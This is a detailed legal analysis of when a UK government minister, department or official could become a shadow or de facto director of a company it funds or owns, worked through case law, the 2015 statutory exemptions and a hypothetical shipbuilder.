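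Bright Law's *Could a lender become a shadow director of a debtor?* notes that the Australian definition covers a person whose "instructions or wishes" the directors are accustomed to follow. This helped the liquidators, because a wish is easier to prove than an instruction, but they still lost before Justice White in 2010 and in the New South Wales Court of Appeal in 2011. The appeal judges held that a person does not become a shadow director merely because the board generally follows their advice. Bright Law's *Buzzle shadow director appeal dismissed* records a second proposition, that a person with a genuine interest of their own to protect, such as a bank with a mortgage, does not become one merely because the board tends to take their advice to avoid their "wrath".

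The reasoning depends on who made the decision. Mondaq's *Not buzzing at shadows* explains that if directors conclude that complying with an outsider is in the company's best interests, the decision is still theirs. Buzzle's directors needed Apple's stock and could either accept Apple's terms or refuse them and face the consequences. Directors normally have to make such choices between unpleasant options.

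English judges take a similar view. Lewison accepted in *Ultraframe* that a lender may "keep a close eye on what is done with his money" and set conditions for its support, even if the directors feel they have little practical choice but to agree. Morgan thought much the same applied to an influential shareholder. Millett, again speaking outside court, said a worried bank could safely send in an investigation team, demand more security, ask for forecasts and a business plan, and advise the company to strengthen its management. In *Re PFTZM*, bank officers attended weekly management meetings for two years without making the bank a shadow director.

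The department could tell the shipbuilder that it will lend a further £50 million only if the yard stays open for five years. This is a condition on the department's own money, and the board can turn the loan down. The department's position is much weaker if it lends the £50 million and then writes every fortnight to say which suppliers to pay, whom to promote and how to vote on the pension scheme. These are decisions about running the shipbuilder, even though the department might honestly describe them as protecting the taxpayer's investment. If the board routinely follows the instructions, *Buzzle* offers little protection.

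*Buzzle* and *Deverell* are in tension. Under *Buzzle*, the Australian case, directors who consider an outsider's wishes and comply for the company's sake have made their own decision. In *Deverell*, Morritt said that compliance could still count towards shadow directorship even if the board had considered the matter first. The two can usually be reconciled by asking in what capacity the outsider was acting. A lender setting conditions for its support has a legitimate role other than that of a director. A person who has no such role, or who goes well beyond it, cannot rely on the board having considered the matter.

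In *Smithton*, Rose called this "hat identification". Smithton, then called Hobart, was a broker that Mr Naggar's Dawnay Day group had set up as a joint venture. The group's parent held 50.1 per cent of the votes and had chosen three of the eight directors. Companies connected with Naggar collapsed in 2008, leaving Hobart with losses of about £4.7 million. Hobart sued him personally, alleging among other things that the three nominees had done what he told them.

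Rose examined each incident separately. The joint venture agreement required the majority shareholder's consent for large commitments, so when Naggar approved spending on furniture and refurbishment, he was acting as that shareholder's chairman rather than managing the company. One nominee remembered his favourite phrase as "In your hands". Hobart's chief executive said everyone knew that if Naggar asked for something, they did it, but Rose gave little weight to general impressions of that kind. She found no evidence that the nominees had acted on his instructions. A government with consent rights in a signed agreement can use them to explain messages that might otherwise look like directions.

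### A board of nine

Suppose the shipbuilder's board has nine directors, each with one vote, and all nine attend, so five votes carry a resolution. Over a year the board makes 60 decisions, and on 20 of them, many about money, the department tells its nominees how to vote.

If the department has three nominees and they always obey, it controls three of the nine votes, and the other six directors can outvote it on all 20 decisions. The department is not a shadow director under *Unisoft* and *Kuwait Asia Bank*, although its nominees may have breached section 173 as many as 20 times. This is true even if the board sides with the department on, say, 15 of the 20 decisions, because the other directors may just have thought that the department was right, rather than complied with its instructions.

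If all five nominees obey the department, it wins all 20 votes even if the other four directors oppose it every time. Five is a governing majority, so the department is very likely to be a shadow director, and its silence on 40 other decisions does not change that. The result would be different if the department had appointed all five and then left them alone, because the power to choose a majority is not an instruction. That is why the Dairy Board escaped liability even though every director was one of its own executives.

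In the last case, the one that should worry an adviser, the department again has three nominees, but the other six directors habitually follow them. The department never writes to the six. Its nominees announce what the minister wants, the six vote the same way, and all 20 resolutions pass nine to nil. If the six comply because the instruction comes from the government, then the whole board is accustomed to act on the department's instructions, and it should not matter that the six heard them second-hand. On these facts, the state is more exposed to liability with three nominees than it would be with five who regularly ignored it.

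Much would depend on why the six directors agreed. They might respect the nominees' judgment, or they might have asked hard questions and been persuaded. A court would want to see the minutes, the papers management put to the board and, above all, evidence of any occasions when the six refused. No case sets a percentage, but if they had rejected six of the 20 requests after a proper argument, a finding of shadow directorship would be much harder to reach.

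### Is it safe to instruct a minority?

A government usually does not become a shadow director by instructing a minority of nominees, provided that nothing else gives it control. But it can have other sources of control that counting nominees does not reveal.

Three obedient nominees could control the shipbuilder's board even though it has six other directors. If four of the six stop coming to meetings, and the quorum rules allow the rest to carry on, the nominees will outvote the remaining two. In *Ultraframe*, Lewison refused to let inactive directors protect a controller, and the same reasoning would probably apply here. The nominees would also have a majority at full attendance if the articles gave each of them three votes, because they would cast nine votes out of fifteen.

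Funding a company can give a shareholder as much control as extra board seats. In *Standard Chartered Bank v Antico*, an Australian case that Hobson describes, Pioneer International owned 42 per cent of a mining company, Giant Resources, and had three nominees on its board. Justice Hodgson said that this was not enough to make Pioneer a director. But Pioneer was also keeping Giant in business with advances that reached $91.4 million. In return, Pioneer chose Giant's accountants, and Pioneer's general manager of finance had to approve every payment Giant made. The decisions about funding and security reached Giant's board as a "fait accompli". Pioneer's three nominees had considered them carefully, but as directors of Pioneer. Hodgson held that Pioneer was a director of Giant and liable for its insolvent trading.

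*Antico* is not binding in England and predates *Buzzle*, but a government's emergency rescue can look uncomfortably similar to its facts. The Treasury may hold a minority stake and a few board seats, lend the company enough to meet the payroll each month and insist on approving its spending. An English court would start from Lewison's sympathy for lenders, but might well think that approving every payment went beyond a lender keeping a close eye on its money.

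A state that instructs only a minority of the board still faces risks. In 2014 the UK government considered extending the definition of shadow director to people who control a single director. According to Witney, it dropped the idea after consulting and instead proposed a power to disqualify anyone who had instructed a disqualified director in the conduct that led to the disqualification. Parliament enacted the power in 2015. New Zealand has gone further. Hobson reports that under its Companies Act 1993, a person who controls just one director can count as a director. In addition, the state may still face a claim for dishonestly assisting a nominee's breach, and an official who took part in the board's work may be found to have become a de facto director.

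### Is shadow directorship hard to establish?

Practitioners disagree about how easily an outsider can become a shadow director. Witney, who had helped the private equity industry's trade body respond to the government's proposals, argues that it is "actually quite hard" and will be relatively rare for a well-advised outsider, even one with strong influence. Devi Shah, a partner at Mayer Brown, gave a different impression when the Court of Appeal decided *Smithton*. In the firm's *Appeal court guidance on de facto directors* (2014), she contrasted the high threshold for de facto directors with the courts' having found shadow directors "on a number of occasions".

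Both are right, but about different defendants. The claims that fail tend to be against institutions with a recognised interest of their own, such as the Kuwaiti bank, Apple and the lender in *Re PFTZM*, while those that succeed are mostly against people who ran the business and left others to hold the title, such as Rosser and Moore. A department that owns shares, sets conditions for its money and leaves the directors to run the company is in the first group. It moves towards the second when ministers start making the company's decisions, which they are most tempted to do when the company is failing and jobs are at stake.

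Governments are also at a disadvantage because they tend to leave more evidence. Hobart may have lost partly because it could not obtain all the correspondence between Naggar and the nominees, and Rose refused to speculate about what the missing correspondence might have contained. A department keeps records, its ministers answer questions in Parliament, and a public inquiry may publish its emails, as happened with the Post Office. A liquidator who suspected officials of instructing a board would often have more evidence than Hobart had.

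No minister or government department was the alleged shadow director in the leading UK cases, from *Hydrodam* through *Deverell*, *Ultraframe* and *Smithton* to *Instant Access*. Those cases are not a complete list, so an adviser should not tell a minister that no UK court has ever found a minister or department to be a shadow director. Establishing that would take a dedicated search of reported and unreported judgments. If a claim came to court, the judge would probably apply the ordinary test first and then consider whether the defendant falls within one of the exemptions for government, which are not available to a bank or parent company.

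## When officials become de facto directors

An official can become a de facto director without giving anyone an instruction. Suppose the shipbuilder's nine directors think for themselves, and a civil servant joins their meetings, argues, votes and has a say equal to theirs. The department is not a shadow director, because the board is not accustomed to following its instructions. But the civil servant may still be a de facto director, because he or she is doing a director's job. To prove this, a claimant does not have to show that a governing majority of the board complied with instructions, or that a habit of compliance formed over months.

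### Holland: acting as someone else's director

The claim in *Holland* failed because Mr Holland had acted only in his capacity as a director of the corporate director. The 42 companies employed contractors, mostly in information technology, and paid them a small salary and regular dividends. The scheme depended on each company paying corporation tax at the lower rate for small companies. But because Mr Holland had set up the trust that held the voting shares, tax law treated him as controlling all 42 companies and added their profits together. On 18 August 2004 a leading tax barrister advised that the companies would ultimately lose, but they went on paying dividends until October without setting aside the extra tax. According to the UK Supreme Court, the only authority for each payment was a computer-generated board minute with a copy of Mr Holland's signature, "for and on behalf of" the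 company that was the companies' sole director.

The trial judge held Mr Holland liable as a de facto director for the dividends paid from 23 August, but only up to the tax that fell due in that period, about £144,000. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and a narrow majority of the Supreme Court agreed.

Lord Hope, who stated the majority's principle about capacity, noted that the tax authority's barrister could not identify anything Mr Holland had done outside his role at the corporate director. He declined to ask whether Mr Holland was the companies' "guiding spirit" or had a real influence over them, because that test would leave people in his position unsure what they could safely do. Lord Collins asked whether Mr Holland was part of the companies' governing structure and had assumed a role that carried a director's duties, and concluded that he had not. Lord Saville agreed with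 both.

Lord Walker, dissenting, called the reliance on capacity "the most arid formalism" and feared it would help cautious people hide behind artificial structures. Lord Clarke, also dissenting, imagined that Mrs Holland had been the corporate director's only director and had paid the dividends because her husband told her to. He thought Mr Holland would surely then have been a de facto director of the 42 companies, and could not see why Mr Holland's being a director of the corporate director should make any difference.

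The majority's reasoning in *Holland* would protect an official who sits on the board of a state-owned company that is itself the director of another company. It offers less protection to an official who simply represents a shareholder. In *Aston Risk Management Ltd v Lee Jones & Ors* (2023), a High Court case, Lee Jones was a director of a parent company but not of its subsidiary. He argued that he had made decisions about the subsidiary as a member of the parent's board. Judge Cawson, who had also been the trial judge in *Holland*, rejected the argument. Because the parent was not a director of the subsidiary, Jones's acts could be interpreted in more ways than Mr Holland's. Jones was also too closely involved in daily business for his decisions to be treated as those of the parent's board. He had become a de facto director of the subsidiary within weeks of joining the venture.

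An official who claims to have acted only for the shareholder makes much the same argument as Jones. The argument will be more convincing if the department has a record of deciding the matter itself than if the official made day-to-day decisions personally.

### The principles in Smithton

In 2014 the Court of Appeal upheld Rose's decision that Naggar was not a director of Hobart. Lady Justice Arden gave the leading judgment and the other two judges agreed, as Corporate Law and Governance's *UK* (2014) reported that day. The High Court quoted her principles at length in *Aston*. In substance they are:

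- No single test is decisive. The court asks whether the person was part of the company's system of governance and assumed the status and functions of a director.
- The court may have to decide in what capacity the person acted. It will usually also have to work out how the company was governed, so that it can tell which acts were a director's.
- What the person did matters more than their job title.
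- A person who honestly believed that they were not acting as a director can still be one.
- The court looks at the person's acts together and in context, although one act may be enough in an exceptional case.
- It is relevant whether the company treated the person as a director, and whether outsiders thought they were one.
- Someone whom the directors consult, or whose approval they seek, is not generally a director, because that person is not making the decision.
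- Acts outside the period in dispute may help to explain what the person was doing during it.

Arden also said that the role need not cover all of the company's business. Her provisional view was that the test is whether someone, alone or with others, has ultimate control over the management of any part of it. A purely negative role, such as giving permission, would not usually count.

The principle about honest belief should worry officials, who tend to see themselves as the minister's representatives wherever they sit. They can take some comfort from *Re Richborough Furniture* (1996), which the UK Supreme Court discussed in *Holland*. The judge in *Richborough* said that a person should have the benefit of the doubt if it is unclear whether they acted as a director or in some other capacity, such as shareholder or consultant.

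### Can the same person be both?

A person can be a shadow director and a de facto director of the same company at the same time. Mr Justice Lewison saw "no conceptual difficulty" with this in *Re Mea Corporation*, and Lady Justice Arden agreed in *Smithton*. For example, a minister's adviser might personally run a shipbuilder's purchasing and instruct the board on everything else.

The two roles can also overlap on a single set of facts. Lord Collins explained in *Holland* that judges had come to treat making major decisions as evidence of de facto directorship, and that a person might make those decisions by instructing the appointed directors. The Solicitors Journal's *Cavendish IP Solutions v On and On Consultants* describes a company whose registered director did as he was told while another man, whom it calls a "de facto and shadow director", ran the company's finances and decided which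 creditors to pay. A liquidator with similar evidence against a department would probably allege both roles, but would have to explain which facts supported each allegation. Millett objected in *Hydrodam* to a claim that did not distinguish between the two.

### Four officials and what would tip the balance

**A board observer who speaks on decisions** is usually not a de facto director. After the Post Office lost its first trial in 2019, ministers agreed that a UKGI lawyer should attend the board sub-committee overseeing the litigation, and Watson did so. He asked questions, challenged the directors and explained what was likely to interest ministers, but he left the decisions to the members because he understood that an observer had no vote. Under the *Smithton* principles, this was not a director's role, however persuasive he may have been. The weakness in the arrangement was that the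 Post Office had never specifically defined what its observer could do.

An official who attends board meetings as an observer could become a de facto director if their vote were counted, if the chair treated an item as settled only when they had agreed to it, or if they started doing the board's work, for instance by instructing the company's lawyers. Minutes that list the observer among the directors would make any of this easier to prove.

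**An official seconded to run part of the company** is at greater risk of being found a de facto director, because control over one part of a business can be enough. Much depends on whether anyone on the board supervises the secondee. Under *Hydrodam*, a person does not become a director by doing work that a manager below board level could properly do. In *Richborough*, the court held that a consultant was not a de facto director, although he had negotiated with creditors and performed some of a finance director's functions. A secondee who runs the shipbuilder's repair yards, reports to its chief executive and can be overruled is a manager. But a court could well find a de facto director if the board has stopped asking about the yards and the secondee settles their budget, closures and contracts with the department.

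A director's title creates less legal risk than people expect. Watson, on secondment from the Government Legal Department, was an "Executive Director" of UKGI, but when he joined, the board reserved part of each meeting for its own members. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Tjolle* (1998), a woman with the courtesy title of deputy managing director was not a de facto director because she had no part in the company's real governance. The judge considered whether a person had proper information, such as management accounts, and had to make major decisions. For a secondee, having both that information and that responsibility is a greater concern than having a director's title.

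The secondee is the obvious person to sue, but a claimant may prefer a defendant with more money. In a case published by the National Archives, the claimants sued Equity Trust over alleged breaches of duty by its employee, a Mr Brown. They argued that Equity Trust was vicariously liable or was itself a shadow or de facto director. A department would rely on *Kuwait Asia Bank* against a vicarious liability claim, although that case concerned appointed directors, not an employee who came to act as one without being appointed.

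**A department whose approval is needed for ordinary business** has, in principle, only the negative role that Arden thought would usually fall outside the test. The Post Office needed government approval for the amount it could pay to settle its litigation, and Watson helped the department and the Treasury consider that amount. Other lawyers advised the company on what the claims were worth. Such a limit protects public money and leaves the directors to decide whether to settle.

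The context in which the department acquired its veto also matters. Mayer Brown thought that Arden's awareness of the joint venture behind Naggar's approvals had clearly influenced her. Even a department with agreed consent rights weakens its position if its officials go beyond approving or refusing proposals and substitute their own choices. For example, an official who refuses a list of supplier payments and sends back a different one has made the payment decision. The claimant in *Aston* relied on similar evidence that Jones had assumed a right to veto payments and had given directions on how the company should operate its bank account.

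**A minister who negotiates in the company's name** may be the quickest to become a de facto director. At a meeting with the hearing company's largest customer, Jones announced, without consulting the directors, that the company would accept £62.50 plus VAT per test in return for earlier payment. The customer agreed at once. The claimant treated this intervention as decisive, and the judge found that in later talks with the customer Jones gave every appearance of being something like a managing director.

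Now suppose the minister flies abroad to help the shipbuilder win an order for two frigates. The minister can praise the yard or promise the buyer a government loan without committing the company. Agreeing a price and a delivery date for the company carries a much greater risk of making the minister a de facto director, especially if the board learns about it from the news. The minister's best evidence against this would be a message from the board setting the terms in advance, or a statement to the buyer that the deal depended on the board's approval, provided the board was really free to refuse.

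Outsiders would seldom mistake a minister for a company director, which slightly weakens the case for treating the minister as a de facto director. But a minister who repeatedly makes bargains that the company then performs would find it hard to deny running that part of its business. One frigate deal would probably not be enough, unless a court saw it as one of Arden's exceptional cases, where a single act is enough.

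### The missing exemption in section 250

Ministers have less protection against de facto directorship than against shadow directorship. The exemptions in section 251(2) of the *Companies Act 2006* only prevent certain guidance and instructions from making someone "a shadow director". Section 250, on which de facto directorship is based, contains no exception for ministers, and Parliament did not add one when it replaced part of section 251(2) in 2015. Irish legislation, by contrast, has expressly excluded de facto directorship.

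A liquidator could try to exploit this by recasting a shadow director claim as a de facto director claim. Suppose a minister sends the shipbuilder's board a letter of advice before every meeting and the board always follows it. If the ministerial exemption defeats the claim that the minister was a shadow director, the liquidator could rely on Lord Collins's remark about instructions. The liquidator would then use the same letters to argue that the minister took the major decisions through the appointed directors and was therefore a de facto director.

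A court would have good reason to reject that argument. Accepting it would leave the ministerial exemption with almost no effect, and Arden's principles already distinguish people who influence a decision from those who make it. The statutory exemption for professional advisers is also confined to shadow directors, but in *Re Kaytech International* (1999), Lord Justice Robert Walker described both kinds of director as people with real influence "otherwise than as a professional adviser". If judges can read that exception into de facto directorship, they can arguably do the same for ministers. Lord Collins's view that "de facto director" need not have the same meaning in every context gives them some room to do so.

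Each of these points can be answered. Robert Walker may have meant only that advisers do not normally take directors' decisions, whereas ministers sometimes do. Lord Hope's principle about capacity may not help someone acting as a minister, because it concerned directors of a corporate director and the judge in *Aston* would not extend it to a parent company's director. Lord Collins, in refusing to widen liability, also thought that Parliament should decide whether to extend de facto directorship to people like Mr Holland. A judge could show the same restraint by refusing a minister an exemption that Parliament did not enact. None of *Holland*, *Smithton* and *Aston* involved a minister, so they do not settle the matter.

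The lack of a ministerial exemption in section 250 probably doesn't matter for a minister who only advises, since a court could reject a claim of de facto directorship without inventing one. It does matter for anyone who goes on to make the company's decisions. Even if judges read the exemption into section 250, it would cover only guidance and advice, not voting at a board meeting or agreeing a price for a frigate.

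## The exemptions for ministers and statutory functions in UK law

Since 26 May 2015, a minister who gives guidance to a company's board does not become its shadow director merely because the directors follow it. A minister who gives the board instructions has the same protection only when exercising a function conferred by legislation.

These rules are in section 251(2) of the *Companies Act 2006*. A person is not a shadow director "by reason only that the directors act" on:

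- advice that the person gives in a professional capacity;
- "instructions, a direction, guidance or advice" that the person gives in exercising a function "conferred by or under an enactment" (the statutory-function exemption);
- "guidance or advice" that the person gives as a Minister of the Crown (the ministerial exemption).

Until 2015 the subsection protected only professional advisers. Section 90 of the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* added the other two exemptions.

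Three Acts define "shadow director". The Companies Act definition governs the general duties, the Insolvency Act 1986 definition governs wrongful trading, and the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 definition helps to decide whom a court can ban from running companies. Section 90 put the same exemptions into all three, and section 91 did so for Northern Ireland's insolvency and disqualification legislation. The government's original clause, described in its explanatory notes to the House of Commons' *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Bill* (2014), amended only the Companies Act. It would have exempted ministers from the general duties but left them open to a wrongful trading claim if the company failed.

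### Why the choice of nouns matters

The main definition of a shadow director refers to "directions or instructions". Parliament included both terms in the statutory-function exemption but left them out of the ministerial one. Because the two exemptions are in the same subsection, a court is unlikely to treat the difference as an accident. If a minister with no statutory power tells a board to keep a yard open, that is an instruction, which the ministerial exemption does not cover.

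The ministerial exemption still has an effect even if guidance is neither a direction nor an instruction, and so could not make anyone a shadow director. The Court of Appeal had held in *Deverell* that advice can count as a direction, and ministers regularly advise companies. The exemption removes the risk that a minister will become a shadow director because a company repeatedly follows their advice.

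### "By reason only"

The words "by reason only" mean that exempt guidance is not enough on its own to make someone a shadow director. They do not protect a person who also controls the board in some other way. Similarly, the exemption for professional advice would not protect a solicitor who decided which creditors the company paid.

The word "only" makes the exemption harder to apply when a minister mixes guidance with instructions. Suppose a shipbuilder's board complies with 20 messages from a minister in a year, of which 16 are guidance and four are instructions. A court might leave out the 16 and ask whether following four instructions was enough to make the directors accustomed to obey. Or it might decide that the claim no longer rests "only" on guidance, and count all 20. Leaving out the guidance seems the better reading, because otherwise one careless instruction would make all the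 minister's earlier, proper guidance count. A liquidator could still argue for the other reading from the literal wording. Even if the 16 messages were left out of the count, they would remain evidence of how the board understood the four instructions.

The government's notes are inconsistent on this point. The notes to the Bill state that ministerial guidance "is not sufficient to meet the definition", which fits the statute. The *Explanatory Notes* (2015) to the Act go further and, read alone, seem to grant immunity, stating that a minister acting officially "will not be considered a shadow director when issuing advice or guidance".

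An adviser should not rely on wording that first appeared in the explanatory notes to the Act. Witney quotes Lord Steyn's view that Parliament does not endorse explanatory notes, although judges can use them to understand a statute's setting and the problem it was meant to solve. Witney also doubts whether judges can use the new wording, since the government published the notes to the Act after Parliament had debated the Bill. The earlier notes to the Bill are therefore better evidence, and they are also closer to the statutory text.

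### Writing as a minister

The exemption covers only guidance that a minister gives "in that person's capacity as a Minister of the Crown". It does not cover a letter the minister sends as the shipyard's local MP or as the trustee of a family shareholding.

The more common difficulty arises when the Secretary of State owns 40 per cent of a shipbuilder and writes to it as its largest shareholder. A liquidator could argue that the minister was acting as a shareholder, not as a minister, because any large shareholder sends such letters. *Holland* shows how seriously judges can take the capacity in which a person acts.

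The minister's argument is stronger. The Secretary of State holds the shares only because of the office, and the next Secretary of State will hold them too. The *Explanatory Notes* paraphrase the statutory words as acting in an "official capacity", which naturally includes looking after public property. The liquidator's reading would also remove the exemption in the companies where ministers are most likely to need it. A careful department would still explain the public policy behind its guidance in the letter itself, and keep the minister's constituency correspondence separate.

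### Exercising a statutory function

The statutory-function exemption is available to anyone exercising a function given by legislation. A financial regulator that orders a bank's board to raise capital does not become the bank's shadow director if it is using powers an Act has given it. The exemption covers even direct commands, so a minister who wants to command a board has reason to look first for a power in legislation.

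A direction clearly qualifies for the statutory functions exemption if it is given under an Act that lets the minister direct the company. Loans are less straightforward. Section 8 of the Industrial Development Act 1982 allows the Secretary of State to give financial assistance to industry, and setting the terms of a loan is part of exercising that power. Telling the borrower six months later which supplier to pay is probably not part of exercising it, unless the loan terms provided for such instructions.

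Ministers can also buy shares, sign contracts and write letters without any statute, under the same common law powers as anyone else, but the exemption does not cover an instruction that rests only on those powers. A liquidator might also argue that a minister who went beyond a statutory power was not exercising it at all. A minister who relies on the exemption should therefore name the Act and the section in the letter of instruction, and a lawyer should check that the power covers that instruction and that company.

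### Who can use the exemptions

Under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975, a Minister of the Crown is someone who holds an office in the UK government, and the term includes the Treasury. Secretaries of State and junior ministers qualify.

Civil servants do not hold ministerial office, so an official who advises a board on his or her own initiative has no ministerial exemption. An official who writes for the minister is better placed, because under the *Carltona* principle the official's act counts as the minister's. That principle developed around statutory powers, and none of the leading cases applies it to section 251. But without it, a minister would have to sign every letter personally to stay exempt, which Parliament can hardly have wanted. It is safer for an official to write "The Secretary of State's view is" than "we think", because the first wording makes clear that the guidance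 is the minister's.

Special advisers, the political appointees who work for a minister as temporary civil servants, can pass on the minister's guidance in the same way, but they have less protection if they go beyond that. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires their code of conduct to forbid them to exercise statutory powers, so a special adviser could hardly use the statutory-function exemption to defend an instruction. A special adviser who texts the chair without the minister's knowledge to say what the board should decide probably has no exemption.

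The devolved governments have less protection than the UK government. Scottish and Welsh ministers hold office in their own governments, so they are not Ministers of the Crown under the 1975 Act and cannot use the ministerial exemption. They can use the statutory-function exemption. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, it is meant to include functions under legislation made by the devolved administrations, and section 90 added Welsh legislation to the Companies Act's definition of "enactment" for this purpose. Because the drafters plainly considered the devolved governments, a court would find it difficult to extend the ministerial exemption to them. If a Scottish minister and a UK minister sent identical letters of guidance to two shipyards, only the UK minister could rely on the ministerial exemption. The Scottish minister would need to have a statutory function or win on the ordinary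 test.

A state-owned company such as UKGI is not a minister. Its staff can deliver a minister's message, but UKGI's own views on how a company should be run are exempt only if legislation has given UKGI a relevant function. Some of its staff are also treated as civil servants, which can make it unclear whose views they are expressing. They could help make this clear by beginning an email with "Speaking for the shareholder".

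### The exemption for parent companies

A state-owned holding company may have a different defence. Under section 251(3), a body corporate is not a shadow director of its subsidiary merely because the subsidiary's directors are accustomed to follow its directions or instructions. This exemption covers even outright commands and does not require the parent to have a statutory function. Corporate groups would find it hard to operate without it.

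The protection applies only to Chapters 2 (general duties), 4 (transactions that need the members' approval) and 6 (contracts with a sole member who is also a director) of Part 10 of the Act. It does not cover Chapter 3, so a parent that is a shadow director may still have to declare its interest in the subsidiary's existing transactions under section 182. The Insolvency Act contains no equivalent exemption for parents. A state holding company that runs a subsidiary by giving its board orders can therefore avoid the general duties and still face a claim for wrongful trading.

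UKGI can rely on section 251(3) only for its own subsidiaries. If a minister owns a company's shares and UKGI merely looks after them, the company is not UKGI's subsidiary.

A Secretary of State who wholly owns a shipbuilder and instructs its board cannot rely on section 251(3), because section 1173 excludes corporations sole from the term "body corporate". If the Secretary of State puts a holding company in between, and the holding company's directors decide what instructions to give, the holding company is exempt from the general duties. The arrangement is much less useful if the Secretary of State tells the holding company what instructions to give. A claimant could then argue that the shipbuilder's directors were following the Secretary of State, and that the Secretary of State was a shadow director of the holding company too.

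A department cannot count on avoiding section 1173 by arguing that the true parent is the Crown as a whole, because the House of Lords judges in the case about ministers' office leases described the Crown differently. Lord Simon called it a corporation aggregate, meaning a corporation with several members, which section 1173 does not exclude. Lord Diplock called it a corporation sole, which the section does exclude.

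### How the exemptions reached the statute book

The exemptions came out of a reform meant to make it harder to control companies from behind the scenes. At the G8 summit the UK hosted at Lough Erne in June 2013, the leaders signed a declaration on the misuse of companies. A month later the business department published a discussion paper, *Transparency and Trust*, which drew 314 responses, according to the government's consultation page, *Company ownership*.

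Witney explains that the paper made no proposals about shadow directors. It dealt with nominees who front companies for criminals, though it accepted that people also appoint nominees for legitimate reasons. It suggested a public register of nominee directors and, more tentatively, a new offence for directors who give up their power to run the company. HSF Kramer's *UK government's response on corporate transparency published* (2014) reports that the government dropped both ideas and decided to make directors more aware of their duties instead.

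In April 2014 the government asked for views on a suggestion from some respondents that controlling a single director should be enough to make someone a shadow director. It later dropped the idea. It was also considering whether to make clear that the general duties apply to shadow directors. Both changes could have affected ministers, who had their own nominees. The Bill that followed in June strengthened shadow directors' duties in what is now section 89 and contained the exemptions for ministers and statutory functions.

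Neither set of explanatory notes gives a policy reason for the exemptions. The most likely explanation is that officials who were about to make shadow directorship more onerous realised that it might apply to ministers. This is an inference from the timing. Witney's detailed history of the reform mentions the exemptions only in a footnote and does not explain them.

A minister sued over events before May 2015 would have a weak argument that official guidance had never made anyone a shadow director. The argument would rely on the notes to the Bill, which describe the clause as one to "clarify" the definition. But the old text exempted only professional advice, and the notes to the Act use the word "refine".

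The House of Lords paid the exemptions almost no attention. Hansard (2015) records a Grand Committee debate on 19 January about the neighbouring clause on shadow directors' duties. Lord Flight and Lord Leigh wanted those duties to apply only so far as was "reasonable, just and equitable", partly because some people do not know that they are shadow directors. Lord Leigh also told the committee that the Bill did not change the definition of a shadow director, although the next clause did. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, replying for the government, did not correct him, and the committee then agreed to that clause and the one after it without debate.

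The Grand Committee debate contains no statement about where guidance ends and instruction begins. A minister's statement on this could matter in court, because *Pepper v Hart* allows judges to consult what ministers said in Parliament if a statute is ambiguous or obscure, or if its literal meaning leads to absurdity. Parallel Parliament's *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* (2015) lists 16 sittings of the Commons committee between 14 October and 6 November 2014. A lawyer with a live case should search the records of those sittings for anything a minister said about what was then clause 79.

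### When guidance becomes an instruction

Parliament has left the key words undefined. In March 1980, an opposition MP complained that "accustomed to act" was not precise enough, and the minister, Mr Eyre, replied that the clause as drafted already did what the opposition wanted (Hansard, 1980). The 2015 Act then made the difference between guidance and instruction decisive for ministers, but did not define it.

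The difference is hardest to draw when the minister controls the money. Suppose the shipbuilder needs £10 million from the department every month to pay its staff. Each month the minister's office sends a letter confirming the payment and giving "guidance" on which contracts to bid for and which managers to keep. Nothing in the letters is phrased as an order, but the board follows every point for a year. The company then fails, and its liquidator sues.

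The department would start with the wording of the exemption, which applies when directors "act in accordance with" guidance, so it covers boards that comply. If regular compliance turned guidance into instruction, the exemption would disappear in the only cases where a minister needs it. Parliament also chose to protect ministers' advice in the 2015 Act, some 15 years after *Deverell*, when it was well known that advice could make someone a shadow director.

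The department would say that its control of the funding makes no difference, because banks control funding too. According to Witney, the judge in *Re PFTZM* gave weight to the fact that the lenders were protecting their own position and that the board could have refused what they offered. It would be strange if a minister with an express exemption were worse off than a bank with none.

The liquidator would answer that Parliament could have exempted ministers' instructions and chose not to. A court must therefore decide whether each letter was an instruction or only advice, and under *Deverell* the sender's label does not settle that. A board that will miss its payroll if it displeases the minister can hardly treat the letters as suggestions. The lender cases are also different, because advice on which managers to keep goes beyond protecting a loan.

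The liquidator also has a constitutional argument. A minister who needs to command companies can ask Parliament for the power, and Parliament can attach safeguards. Ministers would have little reason to ask if they could get the same obedience by calling every order "guidance". The government had also listed "increasing the accountability of those who control company directors" among the aims of the reform. A private equity fund that sent the same letters would have no exemption, and a judge may see no reason to give ministers a bigger advantage than the exemption's wording requires.

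The department must be right that compliance alone is not enough, as must the liquidator that the label isn't either. The question is whether the minister really left the decision to the board. The best evidence would be what happened when the directors disagreed, or what they had good reason to expect if they did. If the board once rejected the minister's preferred contract and still got its £10 million on time, the letters look like guidance. They look like instructions if the money came late that month and an official rang the chair to ask whether the board had "reconsidered".

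In the example the board never disagreed, so the liquidator would have to show in some other way that the money depended on compliance. Putting the guidance and the payment in the same letter makes that much easier. A department can protect itself by putting its conditions in the loan agreement, as a lender's terms, and giving its guidance in a separate letter which states, truthfully, that the next payment does not depend on compliance. No court in the leading cases has had to decide how far this would work.

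### Six sentences to a shipbuilder's board

The following sentences come from a Secretary of State who owns 40 per cent of the shipbuilder and has three nominees on its nine-member board. No single sentence would make the minister a shadow director, but each might count towards the pattern of obedience that a claimant has to prove.

1. *"Naval shipbuilding is a priority in our industrial strategy, and I hope the board will bear that in mind."* This is guidance, and the ministerial exemption covers it. A Scottish minister could not use the exemption, but the sentence is so general that it would hardly count as a direction anyway.

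2. *"Before you decide on the northern yard, I would advise you to get an independent valuation."* This is advice, and it remains exempt even if the board always does what the minister advises. The minister has recommended a step that the board should take before making its decision, and has not told it what to decide.

3. *"I would be grateful if you could confirm by Friday that the redundancies will not go ahead."* The sentence is polite, but the minister has chosen the outcome and set a deadline for the board to accept it. A court would probably call it an instruction, and the ministerial exemption would not apply.

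4. *"The department will lend a further £50 million only if the yard stays open for five years."* A lender's condition like this should not count as a direction at all, so the minister does not need an exemption. If the loan is made under the 1982 Act, the statutory-function exemption offers a second line of defence.

5. *"Using my power under the Act, I direct the company to keep the yard open for twelve months."* This is plainly a direction. It is exempt if the Act named in the letter really gives the minister that power and the minister has followed any procedure it lays down. If there is no such power, this is the worst sentence of the six, because the minister has admitted in writing to giving a direction.

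6. *"I have told our three nominees to vote against closure, and I expect the other directors to join them."* Both halves are instructions, and neither exemption applies. The first half alone would affect only three votes out of nine. The second half asks the rest of the board to follow the minister too, and if they regularly do, the state is close to being a shadow director.

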